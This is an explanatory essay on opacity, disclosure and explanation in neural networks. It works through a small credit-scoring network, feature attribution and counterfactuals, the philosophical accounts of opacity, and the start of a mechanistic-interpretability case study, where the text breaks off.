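# Opacity and lack of transparency in explaining neural networks to their users

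## What opacity, disclosure and explanation mean

When a bank's neural network refuses someone credit, the applicant may be unable to find out why for two different reasons. One is a lack of disclosure, which means the bank has information about the system that it could release but keeps secret. The other is opacity, which means the applicant, the loan officer and perhaps even the engineers cannot tell why the application failed even after the bank has published every number in the network, so releasing more files would not help.

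A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through a long series of simple calculations. Programmers write the form of the calculations, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers in them. Networks and other kinds of machine learning now help to sort people in many settings. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (Burrell, 2016) lists fraud detection, search engines, insurance and loan qualification, and credit scoring. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) adds bail hearings, medical diagnosis and recruitment. Credit is easy to illustrate with arithmetic, although lenders have had reasons to avoid networks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the American scoring company FICO used logistic regression, a much simpler technique, and gave interpretability as a reason.

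### A network of nine numbers

Suppose that the bank's network takes two inputs, income x and debt y, both in units of £50,000. It computes two intermediate numbers and then a score:

h1 = max(0, 2x − y − 0.5)

h2 = max(0, x + 2y − 1.5)

score = h1 − 1.5 × h2

The bank approves anyone who scores 0.08 or more. No real bank uses this network, but real networks do the same sort of arithmetic on a much larger scale. The fixed numbers in the formulas are the weights. Strictly, the constants −0.5 and −1.5 are "biases", but training sets them in the same way. The intermediate numbers h1 and h2, which differ between applicants, are the activations. The "max" turns any negative result into zero, so either activation can be zero for some applicants.

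The applicant earns £30,000 and owes £25,000, so x = 0.6 and y = 0.5. Then h1 = 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, h2 = 0.6 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.1, and the score is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, so the bank refuses the application. If the debt had been £20,000 (y = 0.4), h1 would have been 0.3, h2 would have been 0, and the bank would have approved the application with a score of 0.3.

The weight of 1.5 came from training; nobody at the bank chose it. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on past loans, compares each score with what happened, and moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. If an earlier borrower with the same income and debt repaid, and the target score for people who repay is 1, the network's score of 0.05 is far too low. One step of the usual procedure (gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.1 and the other weights held fixed) lowers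 the weight from 1.5 to 1.481 and raises the score to 0.0519. The final weight results from a great many such steps, one borrower after another, and the bank has no record explaining its value.

The activations are not much better documented. One might name h1 "room to repay", since it rises with income and falls with debt. But h2 has no obvious name, since it rises with both debt and income and lowers the applicant's score. For someone who earns £20,000 and owes £35,000, h1 is zero and a pay rise of £5,000 lowers the score from −0.45 to −0.6, which the bank presumably never intended.

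### Four answers to the applicant

If the bank stays silent, the applicant knows the result and nothing else, possibly not even that a network produced it.

If the bank publishes the weights, an applicant who knows school algebra can work out how the model calculates a score. Near this applicant's position both sums are active, and the formulas simplify to score = 0.5x − 4y + 1.75, so a pound of debt lowers the score eight times as much as a pound of income raises it. The applicant could also discover the perverse effect of a pay rise. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) remarks that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. That is true of this model, which has only nine numbers, but an applicant who doesn't know algebra couldn't use them to understand the score.

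The bank could instead send a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it counted towards the output. This is a post-hoc explanation: somebody computes it afterwards, by a method separate from the calculation that produced the refusal. The most studied method borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team. Start from some baseline applicant, put in the real inputs one at a time, record how far the score moves at each step, and average over all possible orders. With a baseline of zero income and zero debt, which scores 0, the sums are short:

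- Income first: income moves the score from 0 to 0.7, then debt moves it from 0.7 to 0.05.
- Debt first: debt leaves the score at 0, then income moves it to 0.05.

Income's average contribution is (0.7 + 0.05) / 2 = +0.375, and debt's is (−0.65 + 0) / 2 = −0.325. These add up to 0.05, the applicant's score.

Integrated gradients, an alternative method, adds up the network's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. Along this line, h1 switches on five-sevenths of the way and h2 fifteen-sixteenths of the way, so income gets 0.6 × (2 × 2/7 − 1.5 × 1/16), or about +0.287. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) benchmarks a cruder method that multiplies each input by the slope at the applicant's position.

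| Method and baseline | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, baseline of zero income and zero debt | +0.375 | −0.325 |
| Integrated gradients, same baseline | +0.287 | −0.237 |
| Input times slope, no stated baseline | +0.3 | −2.0 |
| Shapley value or integrated gradients, baseline of an approved applicant earning £40,000 and owing £25,000 | −0.10 | 0 |

Debt explains all of the applicant's trouble or none of it, depending on whom the applicant is compared with, and all four rows are correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the same dependence with an even smaller function, the product of two inputs that both equal 1. A baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit equally, and a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second input. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should report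 the assumptions too. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the same effect in a network trained to model a chaotic system, where a new baseline changed the apparent importance of the inputs although the network and the method stayed the same. An applicant who receives "debt: −0.325" in the post is not told that the number depends on a baseline, or how much debt to pay off.

A counterfactual explanation does supply that. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that the score came out as it did because certain variables had certain values, and that with other values, everything else staying constant, a different score would have come out. For our applicant two such statements are true: the bank would have approved the loan had the debt been £375 smaller, or had the income been £3,000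 higher. (At y = 0.4925, or at x = 0.66, the score is exactly 0.08.)

To choose which counterfactual to send, the bank could start, as Wachter and colleagues do, from the smallest change that would alter the outcome. They point out that this may not be the most useful one, since people can change some things about themselves more easily than others, and they suggest giving several. They want explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The £375 counterfactual serves all three purposes reasonably well. For example, if the bank's record of the debt is wrong by £400, the applicant has grounds to contest the decision. But the counterfactual leaves out nearly everything else about the network, including the perverse effect of a pay rise, and it holds only while the bank keeps the same weights.

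### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

The nine numbers in our network fit on a postcard. Reading a trillion weights at one per second, without a break, would take about 31,700 years, and the reader would still not know the reason for the network's output. Lipton's strictest test of whether a person understands a model is "simulatability", which requires that someone can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Our network passes easily. Lipton adds that size matters more here than the type of model, so a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree.

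Burrell's division of the subject into three forms of opacity is still the usual starting point, though later writers have made finer classifications.

One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. Lenders have motives for it, some better than others. Wachter and colleagues mention trade secrets, other people's privacy, and the fear that applicants will game the system. The last concern is realistic, as Lipton describes how borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. The natural remedy for secrecy is disclosure, either to the public or to an inspector bound by confidentiality.

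Technical illiteracy is another form of opacity. Most people cannot read code or follow a formula with a "max" in it. Possible remedies include teaching, plain-language accounts, and experts who read on other people's behalf.

Burrell's remaining form of opacity comes from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it becomes useful. Experts face this form too. The proposed remedies are simpler models, research into the internal workings of networks, and post-hoc explanations like those above.

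Disclosure removes only the opacity that comes from secrecy. Publishing the weights does not help people who lack the algebra to understand them, and it does not shorten the 31,700 years. It can still be a precondition for the other remedies, because outside researchers need access to a network before they can take it apart. A bank can also explain a decision without disclosing its network, though people notice this less often. It could keep all nine numbers secret and still send the applicant a true counterfactual, which is a large part of why Wachter and colleagues favor the method.

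Burrell's "opacity" covers secrecy as well as the other two. In the narrower sense, a system is opaque when a person cannot tell why it gave its output even with full access to it. This sense separates lack of access from lack of understanding, which need different solutions. It also makes opacity relative to the person. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that this person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. By that definition, the nine-number network is clear to an accountant but opaque to a six-year-old.

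### Two meanings of "transparency"

Many authors use "transparency" to mean disclosure and many others use it to mean intelligibility, often without saying which. Lipton calls it the opposite of opacity, so a network with public weights can still lack transparency. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, use it for the extent to which an explanation makes an outcome understandable to particular people. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (2021) instead studies how much detail the makers of a system give to buyers, users and the public. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) also focuses on what developers should disclose, and acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) requires both that people can understand transparent AI and that its owners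 can justify using it.

The ambiguity lets a company call itself transparent because it has published a long technical document, even when its customers rightly complain that they can't understand the system. More disclosure can even reduce understanding. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency* cites earlier work by Pieters in which too much information about a decision system left people more confused and less trusting. The terms are clearest when "lack of transparency" means only that somebody is withholding information and "opacity" covers all other cases.

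### Who is asking

The meaning of "user" also varies between sources. Ras and colleagues count the engineers who build a network as "expert users", while *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restricts the word to those who rely on a system without significantly modifying it, and has a separate category for people whom its outputs affect. For questions about explanation, the useful distinction is between developers and everyone who works with the outputs or is affected by them. A loan officer and a loan applicant are both users in this sense, but they want different things from an explanation.

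The loan officer has to decide whether to rely on this score or override it, and needs some sign of when the network tends to be wrong. The applicant wants a reason for the decision, grounds to challenge it, and something to do about it. Vaassen argues that this last need would remain even if the network were perfectly accurate and fair, because people plan their lives around such decisions and cannot plan around factors they do not know. Developers want to find faults, so they need the activations and training data more than any letter. An auditor, in the terms of *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), asks whether outsiders can reconstruct what the system did without privileged access from the vendor. Auditors also look across many cases, which is how someone would catch the perverse pay rise, since it would probably never appear in one applicant's explanation.

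Some survey evidence suggests that current transparency practices suit builders best. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. All three groups cared most about accurate output and privacy. Builders were more likely than ordinary users to care about understanding how the system works, while ordinary users were more likely than either other group to care about being able to trust the output. Only 28% of ordinary users said that present transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Needs also varied with the stakes. When asked which features would help most, 12% of ordinary users picked a statement of the system's limits for a trivial query, compared with 44% for a health question. The participants came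 from an online panel and the researchers' own contacts, and the questions concerned generative AI tools, so the percentages may not carry over to people a bank has turned down.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that it refused the application because of a short employment history. The applicant changed jobs last year and finds this believable. But the network has no input for employment history. The letter's explanation is plausible, meaning it convinces the person who receives it, but it is not faithful, meaning it does not match what produced the refusal.

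The usual reference for the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though the terms are older. They criticise researchers for often conflating the two, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing whether or not the model's prediction was correct. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For the borrower who earns £20,000, "Your pay rise counted against you" is faithful, but few people would believe it.

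Anyone can check the letter against a network of nine numbers, but checking it against a network of a trillion is much harder. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to judge the explanation can't replace this check, because anyone who could see whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being accurate. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model works.

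Researchers therefore use indirect tests. In a common one, erasure, they delete the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Setting our applicant's debt to zero raises the score to 0.7, which supports an explanation that names debt. But such tests assume that each input contributes independently, which is false even in this network, where £25,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.65 points at an income of £30,000 but has no effect at an income of zero. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because every available test is a proxy and conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

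Jacovi and Goldberg advise judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. The formula 0.5x − 4y + 1.75 is the kind of local straight-line approximation that LIME, a widely used explanation method, tries to fit. It is exact close to our applicant, but at a debt of £20,000, where h2 has switched off, it gives 0.45 and the network gives 0.3. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off £5,000 would be enough gets the right answer from the formula, but an auditor who wants the score itself gets one that is 50% too high.

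## Arguments about what makes a deep network opaque

The idea that opacity is relative to a person comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Most later writers in that field start from a definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Under this definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether and why to believe the result.

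Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers on explainable AI, who mostly treat opacity as an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems, a by-product of their complexity and their use of numbers instead of symbols. On that view, the obvious remedy is to change the system, whereas Humphreys's definition also allows for changing the person or the question.

Almost everything satisfies the definition. An accountant who can recite all nine weights still doesn't know which past loans pushed one of them to 1.5, and if those loans are relevant, the network is opaque to everyone. Whether a network counts as opaque therefore depends mostly on what is relevant, which in turn depends on what someone wants to know. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, welcomes a revision by Durán and Formanek, who ask whether the person can access and survey the steps of the *justification*.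 Müller argues that someone who asks why a bank refused them a credit card wants reasons that would justify the refusal, and a list of causes may not contain any. In the case of the borrower whose pay rise lowers the score, the bank can trace every cause exactly but has no justification to offer.

In earlier work, Humphreys also described simulations as too fast for people to follow. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is irrelevant, because even trivial calculations run too fast to watch and anyone can read the logs afterwards. Slowing the process down wouldn't help much, since a reader might understand every step and still not see how the steps work together.

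### Readable code, unknown algorithm

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in a program, using "transparency" to mean intelligibility to experts rather than the absence of secrecy. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of the code, which is one way of writing that algorithm down. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

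Someone can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which model they wanted to compute, and computed it with two standard software packages. Comparing the results exposed coding errors unknown to their field. Balloon-borne telescopes with correct algorithms and code can still return corrupted data, because cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware. In the credit example, a £400 mistake in the applicant's recorded debt would be a fault in the run, and inspecting the weights would not reveal it.

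For neural networks, the important gap is between code and algorithm. The bank's program is three lines of arithmetic. With the weight of 1.5 changed to zero, the same three lines would implement a different lending policy and approve our applicant with a score of 0.2. With more inputs and different weights, the program could sort X-rays. An engineer who reads the code therefore learns how the machine multiplies and adds, but very little about its decision rule.

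Creel grants that in a small network, someone with the weights could follow an image through every neuron and predict the classification. It would still be unclear why the network classifies well, or how much each neuron contributed. Creel also points out that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms. People wrote and understand the training algorithm, but an applicant's questions are about the algorithm that training produced.

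Suppose engineers train a network to add two numbers between 0 and 99, and it gets every sum right. It might hold something like a table of all 10,000 answers, or it might add the units and carry the ten. The task and the code are the same in both cases. But a network that has stored answers will probably fail on a pair that wasn't in its training data, while one that carries will probably succeed, so the difference matters to anyone who relies on it.

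One of Creel's own cases suggests that the three levels are harder to separate in a trained network than in ordinary software. Google researchers generated images to show what an image classifier had learned to identify as a dumbbell, and the images included forearms and biceps. The researchers suspected that none of the training photographs showed a dumbbell without an arm attached. Creel counts this as run transparency because it exposed a feature of the training photographs, but it also exposed part of the rule the network had learned, which looks like functional transparency. The photographs helped to shape that rule, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the rule before the program runs on any data.

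### Adding one property at a time

People have attributed the opacity of deep neural networks to their size, their continuous numbers, their nonlinear functions, their meaningless internal variables and the way they learn. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) tries to find out which of these is enough on its own to make a network opaque.

He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has *inference-opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has *training-opacity* when they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. Doctors can give either kind of explanation for a diagnosis. They might point to a patch on the X-ray, or say that past patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer.

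Søgaard tests whether a property makes networks opaque by adding it to a model that people already find clear and asking whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the reverse experiment, removing a property from an opaque network, because opacity may have several causes, and removing one might leave the network opaque. Similarly, if a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy. His clear models are a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which works out how often each feature occurs in each class and combines the resulting probabilities. These are thought experiments, and Søgaard himself judges when a model has become opaque.

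Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. Consider a Naive Bayes classifier that decides whether film reviews are favourable. In a 50-word review, four positive words might outweigh two negative ones. In a 100-word review, it might be eight against four, which is still an explanation of sorts. As the reviews grow, the list of words becomes too long for anyone to hold in mind, although each item is as simple as before. A decision tree with a million nested questions has the same problem. Size is not sufficient for training-opacity, because each probability in a Naive Bayes model is a simple statistic of the data, and anyone can recompute one of them no matter how many there are.

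Continuous quantities do not by themselves make a model opaque, although some authors think that people reason better with discrete categories. Small Naive Bayes models use continuous probabilities and are easy to follow, as is a flowchart that asks whether someone is older than 15. Rounding a network's weights to two possible values would therefore not be enough to make the network understandable.

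**Nonlinearity.** A function is nonlinear if its graph is not a straight line, and the "max" in the credit network (engineers call it a ReLU) is a common example. Simple tax systems are nonlinear too, with a threshold below which a different rate applies. Søgaard answers the worry that a chain of such functions might be harder to follow with a two-step example:

- If x is above 30, replace it with 3x + 4. Otherwise leave it alone.
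- If the result is above 15, multiply it by 4 and add 3. Otherwise leave it alone.

An input of 10 stays at 10. An input of 20 passes the first step unchanged and comes out of the second as 83. An input of 40 becomes 124 and then 499. Working through the cases gives the whole function:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| up to 15 | x |
| above 15, up to 30 | 4x + 3 |
| above 30 | 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19 |

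These steps are not strictly ReLUs, because the output jumps from 15 to just over 63 as x passes 15, which a ReLU network cannot do, but the point still holds. A longer chain would be harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes this to its length, which he counts as size.

**Instrumentality.** Søgaard uses this term for a network's reliance on internal variables that nobody has defined, like h2 in the credit network. He argues that a small hidden layer is no more complicated than the combinations of variables scientists use all the time. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density, yet a decision tree with a question about mass would not confuse anyone.

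Networks learn incrementally, from a few examples at a time, and the result can depend on the order of the examples. This is the source of training-opacity, which can arise even in a model with one weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, and after each borrower the training procedure moves it halfway towards 1 if the borrower repaid and halfway towards 0 if not. Anna repaid and Ben did not. If the procedure processes Anna first, the weight rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. If it processes Ben first, the weight stays at 0 and then rises to 0.5. A simple average would be 0.5 in either order. Someone who finds a weight of 0.25 and has no record of the order cannot say how the data produced it, even though the model is so simple.

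Søgaard argues that training history has no bearing on inference-opacity. Because networks start from random weights, there is a tiny chance that an untrained network would start out identical to a trained one. The two would be equally hard to understand, even though only one had been trained. He also notes that some incremental methods, such as the tree-building algorithm ID5R, reach the same result whatever the order of the training data. Those methods do not cause training-opacity, so it must come from sensitivity to order.

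A bank could record the order of the training examples and replay the training, but the replay would show only millions of small changes to the weights, each depending on the values of the other weights at that moment. The size of a large network also makes its training harder to understand.

### Size of what?

Søgaard ends with what he calls a bold empirical hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only cause of inference-opacity, which would require ruling out every other candidate.

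The credit network shows a problem with measuring size by the number of weights. Without its two "max" functions, its nine numbers would reduce to the formula 0.5x − 4y + 1.75 for every applicant. A network with two inputs, a trillion weights and no nonlinear functions would also reduce to three numbers, which a computer could find by multiplying the layers together. So a vast number of weights is not enough to make a network opaque, unless "upon inspection" means without doing any algebra.

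The "max" functions prevent this collapse. Two of them divide the bank's applicants into four groups, each with its own formula. Each function adds a line to the chart of income against debt, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, so a single layer with ten functions could create up to 56 groups, and a layer with a thousand up to 500,501. Søgaard is right that nonlinearity is harmless in a small model, but when a large model has only two inputs, nonlinearity is what makes it hard to summarise. His film-review example does not isolate this effect because the number of inputs grows along with the model.

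He considers the objection that the properties might make a network opaque in combination. He replies that some deep networks have no nonlinear functions, and that people regard other kinds of model as understandable even though they are large, instrumental and incremental. His example is the online random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote and that change as data arrive. The example conflicts with his thesis, which implies that a large forest should be opaque, and it doesn't test size together with nonlinearity.

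The hypothesis that size makes a model opaque also has to count the length of a calculation as size. The rule 4x(1 − x) is short, but if you start with a number between 0 and 1 and feed the result back in fifty times, a change in the fifteenth decimal place of the starting number can completely change the answer. Counting a long calculation as a large model saves the hypothesis, but also makes it rather hard to refute.

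Creel has a more basic disagreement with Søgaard. Creel thinks part of the opacity of complex systems arises because the factors that drive their outputs differ in kind from the ones that people accept as reasons. Anyone can compute the variable h2, which supports Søgaard. But unlike mass, which is useful in many other calculations, h2 has no use outside this one network, and knowing its formula doesn't explain to the borrower why a pay rise should count against them. Size is most of the problem if "saying why" means tracing the calculation, but if it means giving a reason that a person would recognise, even a model with nine numbers can fail.

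### The price of a short explanation

If the problem is that networks are too big, the natural remedy is a smaller description. Søgaard compares this to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary leaves out more. Research on automatic summaries has found that the more they abstract from the original, the more unfaithful sentences they contain. He proposes treating explanations in the same way, by choosing the description that minimises a weighted sum:

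total cost = discrepancy from the network + λ × size of the description

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty for each extra number the reader has to take in. For example, suppose four applicants to our bank have incomes of £30,000, £30,000, £20,000 and £40,000, debts of £25,000, £20,000, £35,000 and £25,000, and scores of 0.05, 0.3, −0.45 and 0.15. The table compares three descriptions, using the average error in the score as the discrepancy.

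| Description | Numbers | Average error | Cost at λ = 0.01 | Cost at λ = 0.03 | Cost at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full network | 9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.5x − 4y + 1.75 | 3 | 0.1375 | 0.1675 | 0.2275 | 0.2875 |
| "Everyone scores 0.1" | 1 | 0.2125 | 0.2225 | 0.2425 | 0.2625 |

When reading takes little effort, the full network is the best description. When it takes more effort, the straight-line formula is best, and when it takes more still, the best description is that everyone scores 0.1. That last description is short but useless, because it would approve all four applicants when the network refuses two of them.

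Søgaard hopes that learning theory, the mathematics of how well models fit data, can make this trade-off precise and provide guarantees. It can help once someone has chosen λ and a measure of discrepancy, but those choices depend on the reader. The straight-line formula gets all four decisions right, so it is perfectly faithful when discrepancy is measured by decisions, and it then beats the full network for any λ above zero.

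Explanations of realistically large networks face a steep trade-off between brevity and reliability. Some methods can delete 95% of a network's weights with only a small loss of performance, but Søgaard points out that a network with a million weights would still have 50,000 left. Feature attributions are short enough to read, but he cites research that found them unreliable. To address training-opacity, he suggests predicting the finished model from a few dozen characteristics of the dataset, though he admits that this leaves out the step-by-step history of training.

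Søgaard also compares networks with the alternative, people, and concludes that networks are less opaque in practice. In his example, a doctor named Mary has had sleep apnea patients who all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When Eric comes in with bushy eyebrows and poor sleep, Mary diagnoses sleep apnea, and Eric suspects that she based the diagnosis on his eyebrows. Mary may not know whether she did, because people's reports about their own reasoning are often unreliable and she may have forgotten most of her earlier patients. A network's calculations, by contrast, can all be printed out, and its owner can keep the training history.

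This seems right for an investigator, who could run a network again with Eric's eyebrows changed, which nobody can do with Mary. It is less obviously right for Eric, who can't read the printout and may not have the right to ask for it.

### Other ways of dividing it up

Several philosophers and lawyers classify opacity differently. Boge, whose work Søgaard discusses, distinguishes *how-opacity*, which concerns how a network changes in response to data, from *what-opacity*, which concerns what it has learned. These resemble training-opacity and inference-opacity, but Søgaard infers, without exploring the difference further, that the two pairs cannot match exactly, because Boge thinks what-opacity is unique to deep networks, while experts often struggle to explain the outputs of other models too.

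An example from Creel may illustrate what Boge means by what-opacity. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, and they have considered using deep learning to choose which ones. Some worry that even a network that chose perfectly might teach them little about new physics, because they could not tell what it had found in the data. A loan applicant has no comparable interest in what a network has discovered about borrowers in general, so what-opacity in this sense is mostly a problem for scientists.

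Zerilli, another philosopher whom Søgaard discusses, calls a model *fathomable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and *intelligible* if a person can inspect it, even if only a piece at a time. A linear formula with 10,000 terms would be intelligible but not fathomable. According to Zerilli, deep networks are neither intelligible nor fathomable.

Søgaard objects that Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity. A rule that reports "confident" if a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise, is nonlinear but easy to follow. This is a good counterexample to the claim that *only* linear models are intelligible, but in the passage Søgaard quotes, Zerilli claims only that linearity is enough. Søgaard also objects that engineers can translate any deep network into a decision tree, so if networks are never intelligible, trees aren't either. That is true, but the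 resulting tree can be enormous. The credit network becomes a tree with two questions and four formulas, while a layer with a thousand units could need half a million formulas. Zerilli's distinction seems worth keeping for auditors, who can often work with a model that they can inspect only in pieces.

The legal scholars Selbst and Barocas draw a distinction that fits the applicant's case better. They call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are too numerous and entangled for people to understand, and *non-intuitive* when people can see the rules but can't make sense of why they should hold. The pay-rise penalty is non-intuitive but not inscrutable, since one line of algebra is enough to find it. A shorter description of the network would show the penalty more clearly but wouldn't explain it. For that, the applicant would need to hear from whoever chose the training data and decided that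 the result was good enough to use.

Müller sorts cases of opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is *shallow* when the affected person doesn't know how a system reached its output but the institution could find out, which is largely Burrell's deliberate secrecy. It is *standard* when the experts don't know either, and *deep* when they could not possibly know. To support the deep kind, Müller argues that an analyst can establish what a particular method reveals about the people in a dataset, but not what future methods, or combining the dataset with another, might reveal. Müller concludes that nobody can properly promise anonymity or give informed consent.

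This problem is real, but a lender with a spreadsheet would have it too, so it isn't specific to neural networks. It also has exceptions, and Müller describes one. A bank asks its customers whether they have ever missed a payment, and each customer secretly tosses a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they answer yes or no at random. If 30% have missed a payment, about 40% will say yes (half of 30%, plus half of 50%), and the bank can work backwards to the true figure. But someone who has missed a payment says yes 75% of the time and someone who hasn't says yes 25% of the time, so a single "yes" can raise the odds that a customer has missed a payment by a factor of three at most. No later method can extract more from that answer. Analysts can therefore sometimes know in advance how much can be inferred from an answer, if they plan for this before collecting the data.

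### "We designed and built them"

These writers all assume that experts lack some knowledge about networks. Matt Welsh wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", and a later contributor to the magazine asked what it would mean to understand one.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think that claims that neural networks cannot be understood are inappropriate at best. They accuse people of applying "mysterianism", the doctrine that the human mind cannot be understood, to machines whose mechanism is known. They argue that experts know the structure of these networks, because people designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. Experts also know how other systems work, from pendulums to databases,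 even though these too behave in ways that nobody can predict or control. In their view, "understanding" is not a technical term in this debate, and people use it to sell AI by making it mysterious.

The opposite view, stated in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", and that researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task. Both views can be right about the credit network. People built the two hidden units, the "max" functions and the training procedure, but the value 1.5 came from training.

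The two sides mean different things by "know". Guest and colleagues mean knowing a network's construction and purpose, while their opponents mean knowing which algorithm the training produced. In Creel's terms, the first is mostly knowledge of the code and the second is knowledge of the learned algorithm. Someone can have one without the other. The engineers of the adding network know every part of it and know that it is supposed to add, but they don't know whether it stores answers or carries digits. Knowing which function a network is *supposed* to approximate also doesn't settle which function it computes. For example, the bank wanted its network to predict repayment, but the network it got penalizes pay rises.

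*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) accepts that a single artificial neuron does nothing mysterious, but argues that it is practically impossible to predict from small models which abilities will appear as networks grow. As an answer to the objection that someone who understands one unit understands a million of them, since they all do the same thing, this is weaker than it seems. Guest and colleagues have already said that unpredictability is compatible with understanding, and the pendulum example supports them.

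Opacity is better understood as the lack of a mechanistic explanation, an idea from the philosophy of science. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts of a mechanism, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour in question. Physicists have all of this for a pendulum, even when they can't predict where it will be in an hour. Engineers know the parts and connections of a large trained network, but they usually can't explain how these are organised to produce a particular behaviour, such as refusing a loan.

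Guest and colleagues are still right to be suspicious of appeals to mystery, and users have particular reason to be suspicious too. A bank that tells an applicant "nobody understands these systems" leaves out much that it knows, including who chose the training data, who set the threshold at 0.08, and who decided to use a network.

Their charge of mysterianism also fits some targets better than others. Søgaard says only that networks are too complicated to take in, and Creel argues that scientists should keep looking for ways to understand them. Müller comes closer to mysterianism, since his standard opacity concerns what experts *can* know, even after research. Evidence can count against that claim, and researchers have already recovered the learned algorithm from a few small networks by analyzing their parts.

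## What dissection and proof show about networks with nothing hidden

One of the best-documented networks that researchers have reverse-engineered adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it themselves for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They had the code, the training data, every weight and every activation, but they still had to work out how the network did the addition.

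The network is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a single layer and about 227,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as a network would if it had stored a table of answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs began to rise, and it reached nearly 100%.

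### Addition on a dial

A dial with 113 evenly spaced marks can add two numbers if its pointer turns by the first number and then by the second. Going past the last mark brings the pointer back round to the start, which has the same effect as taking the remainder after dividing by 113. The network uses five such dials at once, and on each of them an increase of one in the input moves the pointer by a different number of marks: 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.

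On the 14-mark dial, the input 100 belongs at mark 44, because 14 × 100 = 1,400, which leaves 44 after division by 113. The input 50 belongs at mark 22. Together they reach mark 66, which is where the answer 37 belongs. The network does this with sines and cosines. If w is the angle that corresponds to 14 marks, the calculation has three steps:

1. Look up cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first input a, and the same for the second input b. These are the coordinates of two points on a circle.
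2. Combine them with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
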